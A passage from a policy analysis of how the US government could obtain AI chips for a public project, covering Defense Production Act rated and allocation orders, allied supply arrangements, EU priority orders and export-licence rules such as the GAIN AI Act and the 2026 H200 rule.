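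The rules don't mention cloud computing, and a cloud company might contest this reading. If the reading held, though, it would affect some labs much sooner than a delay in new deliveries would. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so they would be more exposed than a company that owned its data centres and rented nothing out. SpaceX would have lost that protection when it agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic.

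### Penalties and protection from customers

Wilfully breaking the rules is a crime. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies* gives the maximum penalty as a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. The fine is less than a tenth of the price of one Vera Rubin GPU, so executives would worry more about prison, and the company about an injunction, a court order to comply. Commerce can also audit a supplier, demand its records and summon witnesses. If it finds an accidental breach, it can tell the company how to correct it, and may treat a failure to do so as wilful.

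Section 707 of the Act would protect Nvidia from claims by customers whose chips were late. Nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act or failure to act that results directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the DPA, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Amazon couldn't collect damages from Nvidia for a delay that the rated order had made necessary. It might have a claim if Nvidia had delayed Amazon's chips longer than the order required, or had blamed the order for a delay caused by an unrelated production problem.

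This protection makes it easier for a supplier to cooperate. Nvidia could obey an order of doubtful legality, receive its usual price and have a defence against claims from customers whose contracts it failed to meet. Those customers would have stronger reasons than Nvidia to challenge the order. However, the Supreme Court held in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) that section 707 does not oblige the government to reimburse a contractor that pays claims anyway.

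Section 708 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements in which competing companies plan together for national defence. Without it, Nvidia, AMD, the memory makers and the cloud companies would risk breaking antitrust law if they met to decide who should give up chips for a public project. An approved agreement gives them a defence against antitrust claims and some breach-of-contract claims. The attorney general must first find that no plan less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose.

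For a project that needs matching amounts of several inputs, such an agreement could work better than separate orders. The companies know where the spare memory and packaging slots are, and officials mostly don't. But joining is voluntary, and a lab would have little reason to offer its own chips. An agreement among the largest companies might also place most of the burden on companies that didn't help negotiate it.

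### Ranking orders and controlling the market

So far the government has only moved its own order up the queue. Section 101(a) of the Act allows that, and also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Under section 101(b), the government can use these powers "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" only if the president finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The president must also find that defence needs can't otherwise be met without disrupting normal civilian distribution enough to cause appreciable hardship.

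The statute requires these findings only for control of the civilian market. Its history supports this reading, because in 1953 Congress kept the priority powers for defence production and generally ended them for the civilian market, except in cases of shortage and hardship. Some summaries apply the requirement too widely, including the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which states that the president may not use any Title I authority without the findings.

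The order for 100,000 GPUs would not require such findings. Nvidia would fill it and could sell its remaining GPUs to any customers it chose. The findings would be required if Commerce told Nvidia how to divide those remaining GPUs among cloud companies, labs and universities.

It is less clear whether section 101(b) restricts a very large rated order. A project that took half of Nvidia's output would transform the civilian market, even if Nvidia remained free to choose among its other customers. The section's wording seems to favour the government, because taking goods for one defence programme is different from directing how everyone else gets theirs. Displaced buyers could argue that the two have the same effect once the programme is big enough. The section gives no percentage of supply above which prioritising orders counts as controlling the civilian market.

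Allocation orders go further than ratings. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions*, in the version current in July 2026, describes three types. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it hasn't yet received. A directive can require a company to stop producing something, or to divert materials or facilities from one use to another. An allotment caps the amount of a material that may go to a particular use.

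A set-aside might suit an AI project. Commerce could, for example, require accelerator companies to reserve 10% of their 2027 output, and the project could place detailed orders later. Commerce would first have to show that ratings alone couldn't meet the need or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the supply available for normal economic activity. It would also need a plan covering the sources and quantities involved, the start and end dates, and the effect on civilian buyers.

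The rules also require Commerce to spread the burden fairly among suppliers, so that no company gives up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. This is a problem for a project that wants only Nvidia chips. If Nvidia makes about 60% of the world's new AI computing capacity, taking 10% of the total from Nvidia alone would use about a sixth of its output and none of AMD's or Google's. A fair allocation would give the project a mixture of chips, and its engineers would have to write software for each type.

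If an allocation did control the general market, Commerce would need the president's approval of the section 101(b) findings. These can be short; in March 2020 President Trump made them for protective equipment and ventilators in one paragraph of an executive order. The shortage of AI chips would make the first finding easy to justify. The second would depend on the project's size and would be hard to defend if the project took 1% of the market.

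The condition may also have a gap. It refers to the distribution of a "material", whereas the allocation power also covers services and facilities. Read literally, the condition wouldn't apply if the government directed the use of computing time in data centres. A directive diverting a cluster from one lab's training run to the public project would come close to the requisition power that lapsed in 1953, though the cluster's ownership wouldn't change. A court might well reject that reading, but the text allows it.

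### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the Act is temporary. Title I lapsed in October 2025, and Congress later revived it until September 30, 2026. Section 2004 of the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, published in the Congressional Record (2026) for September 1, extends it to December 11, 2026. Without another extension, Title I will expire before the first quarter's GPUs are due.

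Short lapses in the Act have usually done limited harm. Neenan and Nicastro count 53 reauthorisations up to 2023, many of them brief, and Congress has often backdated a renewal to cover the gap. The longest gap they mention ran from October 1990 to August 1991, through the Gulf War. Sections 707 and 708 are permanent. The government can also use the priority power in the Selective Service Act, but it covers only goods for the armed forces and the nuclear programme, so a civilian AI agency couldn't rely on it.

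The Act's repeated expiry still complicates planning for a company that sets production two years ahead. Nvidia would have to decide whether to reserve memory for a rated order that might lose its legal basis before delivery. An ordinary contract with firm payment terms would reassure Nvidia more than the rating would.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no companion bill had appeared in the Senate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would let the government control the general civilian market only to address a national emergency declared by the president, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Control could last up to a year, plus up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that the extension was essential.

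In the bill's text, the emergency requirement is part of section 101(b), so it would restrict market control but not ordinary rated orders, although the Congressional Research Service describes it as a limit on all of Title I. A federal project could still place a rated order for 100,000 GPUs without a declared emergency. Even for market control, the requirement may be easy to meet, since the president can declare the national emergency himself. The time limit of a year and a half could matter more. It is long enough to fill one large order for chips, but probably too short for a programme that needs each new generation of hardware.

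The bill would also affect rated orders directly. It would strike "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so the president would have to deem an order necessary, which would slightly weaken the case for a loosely defined AGI programme. The bill would also raise the maximum fine to $100,000 and send legal challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Agencies would have to list every priority rating they had used in a yearly report to the committee that coordinates the Act, making it harder to favour an AI project quietly. But they could waive rules to speed up purchases of critical technologies, a category that probably includes advanced accelerators because it covers many export-controlled goods.

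### The argument over using it more widely

Officials showed in 2026 that they were willing to consider the Act for AI. In February the Defense Department threatened to use it against Anthropic, which had refused to drop its restrictions on using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk instead.

The threat against Anthropic required a broader reading of Title I than a chip order would. Anthropic could have argued that the department wanted a product it didn't sell, a model without those restrictions, and that its usage policy was part of its regular terms of sale. Both are grounds for refusing a rated order. The department could have replied that it wanted an existing product and that such restrictions don't count as terms of sale for this purpose. Nvidia couldn't make a similar argument, because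 the project would be ordering the same GPUs that everyone else buys.

In November the *Washington Post* reported that officials had discussed using the Act as leverage over Nvidia's board. The Pentagon denied it. Title I gives the government no power to choose a company's directors or executives, and a rated order has to meet the needs of an approved programme. But the board would have to take a threat to use the Act seriously, even if it expected to win in court. A lawful order would still force Nvidia to disappoint customers who are already designing their own chips, and an allocation order could interfere with much more of its business.

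The Congressional Research Service summarises supporters of broad use as regarding the Act as central to the industrial capacity that national security requires. The practical case for using it for an AI project is strong because the law and procedures already exist, a supplier has to answer within weeks, and the government pays the normal price. The government can also get chips in 2027 that it might not otherwise be able to buy until 2029. If a rival state seemed close to a decisive lead in AI, a five-day delay for other American buyers would look minor.

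Critics, including the libertarian Cato Institute in an October 2026 critique, object that the Act distorts markets unnecessarily. Prices and contracts move chips to the buyers who expect to gain most from them, whereas a rating moves them to whichever programme an official has approved. Buyers who fear losing their place may order extra chips, which makes the shortage worse. Suppliers may be less willing to build plants if the government can decide whom they serve. Critics also object that each new use of the Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War, stretches the meaning of "national defense" a little further. Some members of Congress objected when the Biden administration used Title III for clean energy, although others had complained that the Trump administration was too slow to use the Act against COVID-19.

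The economic objection depends heavily on scale. One order for 1% of the market would hardly change anyone's investment plans, particularly if the government said it was a one-time purchase. But every lab would have to allow for a standing claim on a quarter of output when planning its next model. The concern about leverage applies even to small orders, since a company may agree to an unrelated demand to avoid one.

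## Getting chips made abroad through allied governments

Suppose Nvidia accepts the rated order for 100,000 GPUs and passes the rating on to its suppliers, so that TSMC in Taiwan and SK Hynix in South Korea receive purchase orders marked DO-A7. US rules don't require either company to give these orders priority. Under eCFR's *Special Priorities Assistance*, the part of the rules that deals with foreign suppliers, priority ratings have "no legal authority outside of the United States". TSMC might still move the order up its queue to please a large customer or the American government.

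### Using what Nvidia has already booked

A refusal by TSMC would hardly matter for standard GPUs, because the government would use the same chips as Amazon. Nvidia could leave the production schedule unchanged and send chips meant for Amazon to the government instead.

Nvidia could also ask TSMC to make Rubin processors with any 3-nanometre capacity it had reserved for less urgent products. That would take longer, because wafers already in production can't change design, and it would help only if Nvidia could find matching memory and packaging.

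A chip of the government's own design is much harder to get made. Nvidia's reservations at TSMC are for Nvidia's products, so TSMC would have to agree to make another customer's chip instead.

In return, the US government can offer to help foreign chipmakers get priority from American suppliers. A company in any foreign country can ask the Pentagon for authority to place rated orders with American suppliers in support of an approved programme. If the Pentagon endorses the request, the Commerce Department decides whether to grant it. For example, TSMC could apply for priority on American chipmaking tools or spare parts, and the government could support the application if TSMC moved the project's wafers forward. The American toolmaker would have to comply with the rated order, although TSMC would still be moving the wafers forward voluntarily.

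### Factories on American soil

A rating does bind a supplier's plants in the United States, whoever owns them, and the important ones here are TSMC's in Arizona. On TSMC's *Q2 2021 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021), executives said they planned for the first Arizona fab to make 20,000 wafers a month on the 5-nanometre process from early 2024. The fab began volume production in late 2024, on a 4-nanometre version of that process. Rubin's main processors need the 3-nanometre process, which the second Arizona fab should start running only in the third quarter of 2027.

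Once that fab is running, wafers may be the easiest part of the order to fill. A wafer holds about 60 dies of the largest size that TSMC's machines can print, and a Rubin GPU uses two. If two thirds of the dies work, each wafer yields 20 GPUs, so 100,000 GPUs take 5,000 wafers. A fab of the size TSMC first planned for Arizona could start processing that many in about a week.

The wafers would then need packaging and memory. When TSMC began making Nvidia's previous generation of processors in Arizona in 2025, it still had to send the wafers to Taiwan for advanced packaging. By then, Amkor had announced plans to open a packaging plant in Arizona in 2028, and SK Hynix had announced plans to open a memory-packaging plant in Indiana the same year. Until plants like these are running, a rating can put the project first at the Arizona fab without getting it a finished accelerator any sooner.

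Micron is American but makes most of its advanced memory in Asia, so its position is probably like Nvidia's. The government could make it deliver to rated customers first from whatever its foreign plants produce, but couldn't use a rating to direct the plants.

### Asking through defence ministries

The Pentagon's security of supply arrangements let it ask companies in partner countries for priority delivery, and let those countries ask the same of American companies. The Pentagon lists 18 partners: Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Canada has a separate memorandum with the Commerce Department that works in much the same way.

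The list includes South Korea, home to Samsung and SK Hynix, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips. Taiwan is not on the list, probably because defence ministries sign these arrangements and the United States has no official diplomatic relations with Taiwan. The Pentagon therefore has no such arrangement to use with Taiwan's chip factories, which matter most to an AI project.

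According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs)* (2021), the arrangements "confer no legal obligations", and a foreign company could benefit from priority in the United States and later fail to meet an American request. The Service suggested that Congress could discourage this by suspending the arrangement with a country that didn't comply. Threatening South Korea with suspension would be awkward, since the United States would lose its own channel for requests to the memory makers.

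The promises are also uneven. Defense.info's *Working Allied Defense Supply Stockpiles* (2023) describes an agreement with Denmark in which the United States offers assurances under its priority system, while Danish firms voluntarily agree to make "every reasonable effort" to help. An American supplier must obey a rated order for a Danish programme, but a Danish supplier that refuses an American order risks only its reputation.

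Seven partners have published codes of conduct for companies willing to give American orders priority, but the Pentagon lists no code for Japan or South Korea. If a company hasn't joined a code, the Pentagon asks the defence ministry of the company's country to approach it. A request to SK Hynix would therefore go through officials in Seoul, who might want to know what South Korea would get in return. The arrangements cover only the Pentagon's contracts and orders, so an AI project under the Energy Department would have to buy through the Pentagon or negotiate its own terms.

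A trade agreement could turn such requests into firmer promises, for example by exchanging lower tariffs for a share of factory output. But American buyers pay part of any tariff, which weakens the threat to raise one. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), models a 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan. If buyers paid 60% of it, a 100-megawatt American data centre would lose $172 million over its lifetime, about as much as from opening three months late.

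### What happened when governments asked Taiwan for car chips

Governments have persuaded TSMC to change its priorities without any legal power over it. Carmakers had underestimated how quickly sales would recover from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and by late 2020 they were short of chips. General Motors and an American car industry group were among those in the United States who contacted Taiwanese officials in December, according to Gulf Times' *Taiwan chipmakers vow best effort to ease global auto chip shortage*. The European Union followed, then Japan and Germany in January. Taiwan's economics ministry asked local chipmakers to give extra capacity to automotive customers, and its minister, Wang Mei-hua, met TSMC executives and later phoned them.

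TSMC's factories were full, and at first it told the ministry only that it would put car chips first if it could find more capacity. Within days, on 28 January 2021, it announced that it was moving car chips through its fabs faster and reallocating wafer capacity to them, according to Reuters' *TSMC ramps up auto chip production as carmakers wrestle with shortages* (2021). By April it had worked with other customers to adjust their delivery schedules, Taiwan News reported. In May, just after the US Commerce Department held a second round of meetings with chipmakers and buyers, TSMC told the Taipei Times (2021) that its "unprecedented actions" included taking capacity from customers in other industries.

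The actions raised output quickly. In the first half of 2021, TSMC made about 30% more microcontrollers, the small processors that run many of a car's functions, than in the same period of 2020, and it expected an increase of close to 60% for the full year. Carmakers benefited later, because a chip took at least six months to pass through the tiers of suppliers between TSMC and a car factory. In July, C.C. Wei expected the shortage to ease greatly for TSMC's customers that quarter. In October, ten months after the first requests, he still expected carmakers' production problems to ease over the coming quarters, according to SemiMedia's *TSMC* (2021).

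An AI project might see results sooner, since finished accelerators reach a data centre through far fewer companies, but it would be asking for much more. Car chips made up only 3% of TSMC's sales in 2020, according to Engadget's *TSMC ramps up auto chip production as carmakers wrestle with shortages*, so raising their output by 60% took capacity worth less than 2% of sales. The share was higher on the older processes that microcontrollers use. High-performance computing now brings in 68% of TSMC's revenue, so taking a quarter of it would redirect about 17% of the company's business, roughly ten times the share that the extra car chips took in 2021. An order for 100,000 GPUs, at about 1% of the AI server market, is closer in scale to the car-chip request.

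The politics would also be harder. In 2021 the American, European and Japanese governments all wanted the same thing, so meeting one request helped with the others. They could also easily show the need, because assembly lines were idle. A request for an AI project would take chips from Amazon, Google and other large TSMC customers, and rival governments might ask TSMC to refuse it. The 2021 episode is good evidence that TSMC will temporarily prioritise a small class of products, but weak evidence that it would give one government a lasting claim on its most valuable factories.

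### Priority orders under foreign law

The European Union has had its own priority-rated orders since the Chips Act of 2023, and in June 2026 the European Commission proposed a replacement, the Chips Act 2.0. Freshfields' *When Chips Run Short* (2026) finds that the new text keeps the old definition of a crisis almost word for word but widens the range of companies that could receive an order, from chip factories to the whole supply chain. The proposed European orders differ from the American ones in several ways:

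| | US rated order | EU priority-rated order, 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| When officials can use it | At any time, for an approved defence programme | After the Council of the EU declares a semiconductor crisis, for up to 12 months at a time |
| Who must accept it | Suppliers in the United States, with limited exceptions | Companies with a special EU status, or that accepted the duty in return for public support |
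| Whom it serves | The approved programme | Critical sectors and their suppliers, if they couldn't prevent the shortage themselves |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 and a year in prison | 1.5% of daily turnover for each working day of refusal |

An AI project would have trouble meeting the European test. The shortage must be so bad that it stops the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products in critical sectors, with serious effects on how those sectors work. A shortage that kept hospitals from replacing their scanners would qualify. One that delayed the opening of a new training cluster by a year probably wouldn't, because it wouldn't interrupt anything already running. However, the critical sectors include defence, public administration and digital infrastructure, and the definition gives the Commission a good deal of discretion. A war or blockade that shut TSMC's factories could meet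 the test, but it would also leave few chips to allocate.

European orders could also secure few AI chips, because the EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones. The EU is strongest in chipmaking machines, especially ASML's. But the proposal covers orders for chips, intermediate products and materials, so it probably wouldn't cover machines.

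The proposal could matter more as a defence against American priority. If a European chip supplier received a priority order from another country, it would have to inform the European Commission, which could consider imposing its own order. A European order would take precedence over the supplier's other obligations, and the supplier wouldn't owe damages for the contracts it had to break. During a declared crisis, an American request might therefore prompt an EU order that would take precedence over it. None of this is law yet, but the EU's institutions aim to adopt the act in the second quarter of 2027, according to Astrid.

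Individual governments have emergency powers too. South Korea's price stabilisation law lets officials direct the production and shipment of scarce goods, and they used it for face masks in 2020 and for urea solution, which diesel vehicles need, in 2021. Companies that take Japanese subsidies for advanced chip plants must agree to keep producing for at least ten years and to respond to requests for more output when supplies are tight. Taiwan has mobilisation laws for wartime and controls exports of strategic goods, and its government owns about 6% of TSMC through a development fund. But when Taiwanese officials wanted help with car chips in 2021, they asked for it rather than ordering it.

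In September 2025, the Dutch government issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law, giving itself a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries soon faced shortages. The Dutch minister suspended the order in November. The Dutch government had legal control over Nexperia's head office, but the company still needed a factory under the Chinese government's control to finish its chips. An AI project would face the same difficulty if it had priority access to wafers in one country but needed memory or packaging from another.

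### What allies coordinate now

In December 2025, the US government launched Pax Silica, a coalition meant to secure key parts of the AI supply chain. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign its declaration, but Taiwan was not. The Trump administration has said it will create an investment consortium to support the coalition. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call Pax Silica a good first step, but find that officials have given few indications of how it would work beyond a programme to promote American AI exports. They also suspect that its work on data centres may focus largely on the Gulf states.

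The paper's own proposal is a "loose network" of democracies without a formal international structure. Members would approve one another's investments faster, invest together in supplies that depend on China, such as many critical minerals, and share research on AI safety. Governments would also use export rules to steer chips towards members. The aim is to get more data centres built in democracies. The paper leaves it to the market to decide which allied buyers get chips first.

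The paper is sceptical of the kind of priority an AI project would want. It warns that using the Defense Production Act to rank customers for scarce parts "risks misfiring", and it favours governments unlocking supply over directing it. The warning concerns electrical equipment such as transformers and turbines, but the objection applies to chips as well. The argument is good for policy over five years but less helpful over one, because governments can't unlock supply from factories that companies are still building.

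### If several states shared a project

If the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan jointly ordered 400,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, the order would cost about $46 billion, or 5% of expected AI server sales in 2027.

The simplest arrangement is for an American agency to place the whole order and for the other governments to reimburse it. The agency can use a rating, and Nvidia can fill the order from its existing supplies. The US rules also cover foreign governments and international organisations such as NATO and the United Nations. If the project were its own organisation, it could sponsor a request for a rating, and the Pentagon and the Commerce Department would decide whether to grant it. In either case, American officials control the project's place in the queue. If the five governments ordered separately, all but the United States would be worse off, because they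 would compete with one another and each need American approval for a rating.

Outside the United States, each factory's host government decides whether the project's orders get preference. A treaty could commit members to give the project equal priority under their own laws, but some would need new legislation first because their current powers are mostly for emergencies. Contracts with TSMC and the memory makers would be quicker and need only the companies' consent.

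The members would then have to share the chips. The EU's proposal for common purchasing is one model. In a crisis, the Commission could buy on behalf of two or more member states under an agreement that sets prices, quantities and delivery times, and each state would control the use and resale of what it received. This works well for chips that each country wants to use separately, but badly for a project meant to build one very large machine.

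The alternative is to keep the chips together and share time. A member that paid 10% of the cost could have 40,000 GPUs all year or all 400,000 for about 36 days. The total computation is the same, but only the shared machine allows a training run that uses every chip at once. Running finished models for users needs chips every day, so members might keep some at home for that and pool the rest.

A member's access to a shared machine depends on the agreement behind it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a country relying on computing power abroad could lose access in a crisis, when it needs it most. A member might therefore insist on hosting part of the project. South Korea would have good reason to, since it makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory but has no large AI data centre publicly known to be in operation. However, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large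 data centre takes 40 months from approval to operation in South Korea, compared with 24 in the United States. They put the cost of a one-year delay at about $550 million for a 100-megawatt American site, and this project would need more than ten times that much power.

A country that hosts a bottleneck can ask for a return far larger than its share of the costs, because without its input the other members' contributions produce nothing. Suppose, to simplify, that the project is worth 100 and needs chip designs from the United States, wafers from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. If any one of them withdraws, the value falls to zero, so each can claim that its participation is worth the full 100, but there is only 100 to divide among them. The Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing joint gains, gives each member the average value it adds across all the orders in which the members could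 join, which in this case is a third of the total.

A second memory supplier changes the division. If Micron could provide a quarter of the memory, the United States and Taiwan could achieve a value of 25 without South Korea. South Korea's Shapley value would then be 25, and the other two would have 37.5 each. South Korea could try to raise its share by restricting memory exports, but Samsung and SK Hynix would lose sales.

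These demands will be strongest when the project needs new capacity or its own chip. A country whose factories are sold out loses little by refusing, so it can hold out for computing time, a data centre or help with its defence. It has much less to bargain with when the project takes finished GPUs from Nvidia, because Nvidia has already contracted for the memory and wafers in them. Taiwan appears to have the strongest position because any other country would need years to replace its factories, but it depends on American weapons, which may limit how hard it would bargain.

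## Steering chips through export licences

American priority ratings have no legal force in Taiwan, but American export law covers many of the chips made there. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States controls certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Nvidia may therefore need an export licence to send a GPU from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi, even if the chip never passes through the United States. The Commerce Department can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, but it can't use the licence to make Nvidia deliver the GPU to someone else.

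### Who gets the chips from a refused sale

Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders 20,000 H200s, which are two generations older than Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, and Commerce refuses the licence. If the chips are finished, Nvidia looks for another buyer. If the wafers are in production, they will still become H200s. If production hasn't begun, Nvidia can ask TSMC to use the capacity for Blackwell GPUs, the generation in between, which TSMC makes on closely related processes. TSMC can't use that capacity for Rubin's main processors, which need a newer process.

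The chips then go to the next customers in Nvidia's queue, often a frontier lab or a cloud company that rents to one. If Nvidia divided the 20,000 chips the way the industry's new chips were divided in 2025, the five largest labs would get to use about 8,800. A public project would get none unless it had already placed an order, and even then Nvidia would decide its share. Refusing exports could therefore leave the project further behind the labs than it was before.

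It would also free very few chips, because Nvidia already sells hardly any H200s to China.

To send freed chips to the project, the government would need a further rule tying exports to the project's orders. For example, Commerce could license a sale abroad only if Nvidia had first offered the same chips to the project at the same price, or it could require Nvidia to certify that none of the project's orders was late. The government could also combine a licence refusal with a rated order, which would give the project first claim on the freed chips.

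A licence condition gives the government leverage only if the seller wants to export, and in a shortage the seller may not want to very much. Suppose the project is waiting for 25,000 Rubin GPUs, and Commerce won't let Nvidia ship 20,000 to a Gulf buyer until the project has received them. Nvidia could supply the project first, or it could give up the Gulf sale and sell those 20,000 to Amazon for about the same price. The condition has more force where Nvidia especially wants the foreign sale, perhaps because American customers don't want an older chip or because Chinese developers might otherwise switch to Huawei. But the chips in such sales are mostly ones that a frontier project wouldn't want either.

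### First refusal for American buyers

The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed in 2025, is the closest Congress has come to writing an order of priority for chip buyers into export law. Its sponsors wanted American small businesses, start-ups and universities to get the latest GPUs before foreign customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*.

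The text on the Senate Banking Committee's website covers sales to "countries of concern", a group of about two dozen that includes China. A company applying for a licence would have to certify that it had given US persons a right of first refusal by offering them the chips through a public notice. It would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American requests, as Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips* explains. A House draft, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) published that October, would have required Commerce to deny any application without the first-refusal certificate.

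The Senate passed the measure on 9 October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Senators were voting on the whole bill, so the margin is weak evidence of support for the chip provision. The House version didn't include that provision. By early December, people following the negotiations no longer expected it to survive, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*, and Congress left it out of the final law.

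Nvidia had said in September that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill would restrict competition worldwide. The Semiconductor Industry Association also opposed the bill, while Microsoft, a very large chip buyer, supported it. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged Republican senators to drop the measure. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* reports his argument that China was quickly reducing its reliance on American chips and that American firms should be free to sell more widely.

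Two think tanks also opposed the bill. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* warned that the bill would damage the global market for American chips. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill would cover even older GPUs, and compared it to the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for licensing chip exports worldwide.

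Supporters said American customers shouldn't have to queue behind China's technology giants. MacKenzie, in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, pointed out that Nvidia was developing a chip for China, the B30A, that was more powerful than the H100. Nvidia said its foreign sales kept no American customer waiting, and supporters could reply that, if so, a promise to serve Americans first would cost the company little.

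That reply works for first refusal but not for the backlog condition. With demand still ahead of supply in late 2026, Nvidia could hardly certify that it had no backlog, so the Act would have come close to banning sales to the listed countries. American buyers would have gained only if they wanted the same chips, or if Nvidia could use the production capacity to make chips they did want.

A public project would have gained very little, because at best it would have had the same right as every American company, and a public notice probably favours buyers with cash and an empty, powered building. To give the project priority, Congress would have had to name it in the Act or give it a period to buy before anyone else.

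Banks has since turned to a different kind of control, his AI OVERWATCH Act. He got it into the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Under the original House version, which Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, Congress could review and block chip sales to countries of concern much as it can with arms sales. That version would not give any buyer priority access to chips.

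By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In early December lawmakers were still deciding whether the final version should tighten chip controls.

### The January 2026 rule for China

The Trump administration adopted some of the GAIN AI Act's ideas weeks after Congress dropped it. On 8 December 2025 the president announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously denied licences for these sales by default. Under the new rule they decide case by case, provided the exporter certifies that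 it meets a list of conditions.

The rule limits a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 15,800. The limit is 21,000, so the H200 qualifies, while Nvidia's newer flagship GPUs exceed it. The rule also limits memory bandwidth.

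Three of the conditions protect American supply. One requires the exporter to certify, with supporting data, that the sale won't delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States. This covers orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, so Nvidia can't delay an American order for Rubins to sell H200s. Another bars exports that would divert foundry capacity, anywhere in the world, from making similar or more advanced chips for American users.

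The third condition caps exports of a chip to China and Macau, measured in total TPP, at half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States since that chip went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American users, it could send up to 300,000 to China, a third of the combined total. Because the count goes back to the launch, Nvidia could send most of those 300,000 in a single year, even if Americans bought very few that year. The cap limits China's share of a particular chip but doesn't reserve new chips for anyone.

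The first two conditions evidently don't ban sales outright in practice, since Nvidia has made some under licence. Read literally, they might block all sales, because Nvidia can't meet American demand. However, the rule allows for "normal lead times", so an American customer who expects to wait a year may not count as delayed if its chips arrive on schedule. Chips already in stock also don't use any new foundry capacity. Under the rule, officials are to check the certificates routinely, though they would find it hard to prove that using a wafer for China had deprived an American buyer of one.

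The government defends selling H200s to China on different grounds. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

Commerce could make this rule favor a public project by changing a few words. The certificate would protect the project's orders first, rather than protecting all customers in the United States. Commerce could make the change quickly, since export law allowed the January rule to take effect without prior notice or public comment. Officials would need a national security reason, but the January rule already gives one for protecting American supply.

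The preference would still apply only to sellers that wanted to export older chips to China. To gain much influence over Rubins, Commerce would have to attach the same condition to licences for countries that can buy them.

The fee could also help fund a project's chips. Every $1 billion of H200 sales would bring the government $250 million, enough for about 2,200 Vera Rubin GPUs at the price implied by Nvidia's figures. Congress would have to direct the money to that purpose, and the project would still need a place in the queue for chips.

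### Licences for state-backed buyers abroad

The United States has used export licences to approve chip sales to particular state-backed companies in the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two companies to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. The companies were G42, an Abu Dhabi company with close ties to the government, and Humain, which is owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements.

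An earlier plan was much larger. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there.

These arrangements come close to allocation because they name the buyers and the quantities. But a licence only permits G42 to receive the chips and gives it no claim on Nvidia's production. G42 still has to agree a price and a delivery date, and the licence doesn't help if Nvidia delivers late.

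A federal project in Virginia needs no export licence, so Commerce can't help it by granting one. Commerce could instead withhold the two Gulf licences, which would make up to 70,000 GB300s available to other buyers if Nvidia had not yet shipped any of them. If the project was willing to use this older generation, it could claim the chips with a rated order, but it would have to compete with the labs for them if it didn't have one.

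Licences matter more to a project shared by several governments, because its location and ownership affect whether it needs them. In November 2026 the United States added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, although the exporter must report the sales. A project headquartered in Washington might therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while one headquartered in Singapore would need American permission. Needing permission would let the United States veto the project's growth even if the other members paid for most of the project.

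### Chips that Chinese companies rent overseas

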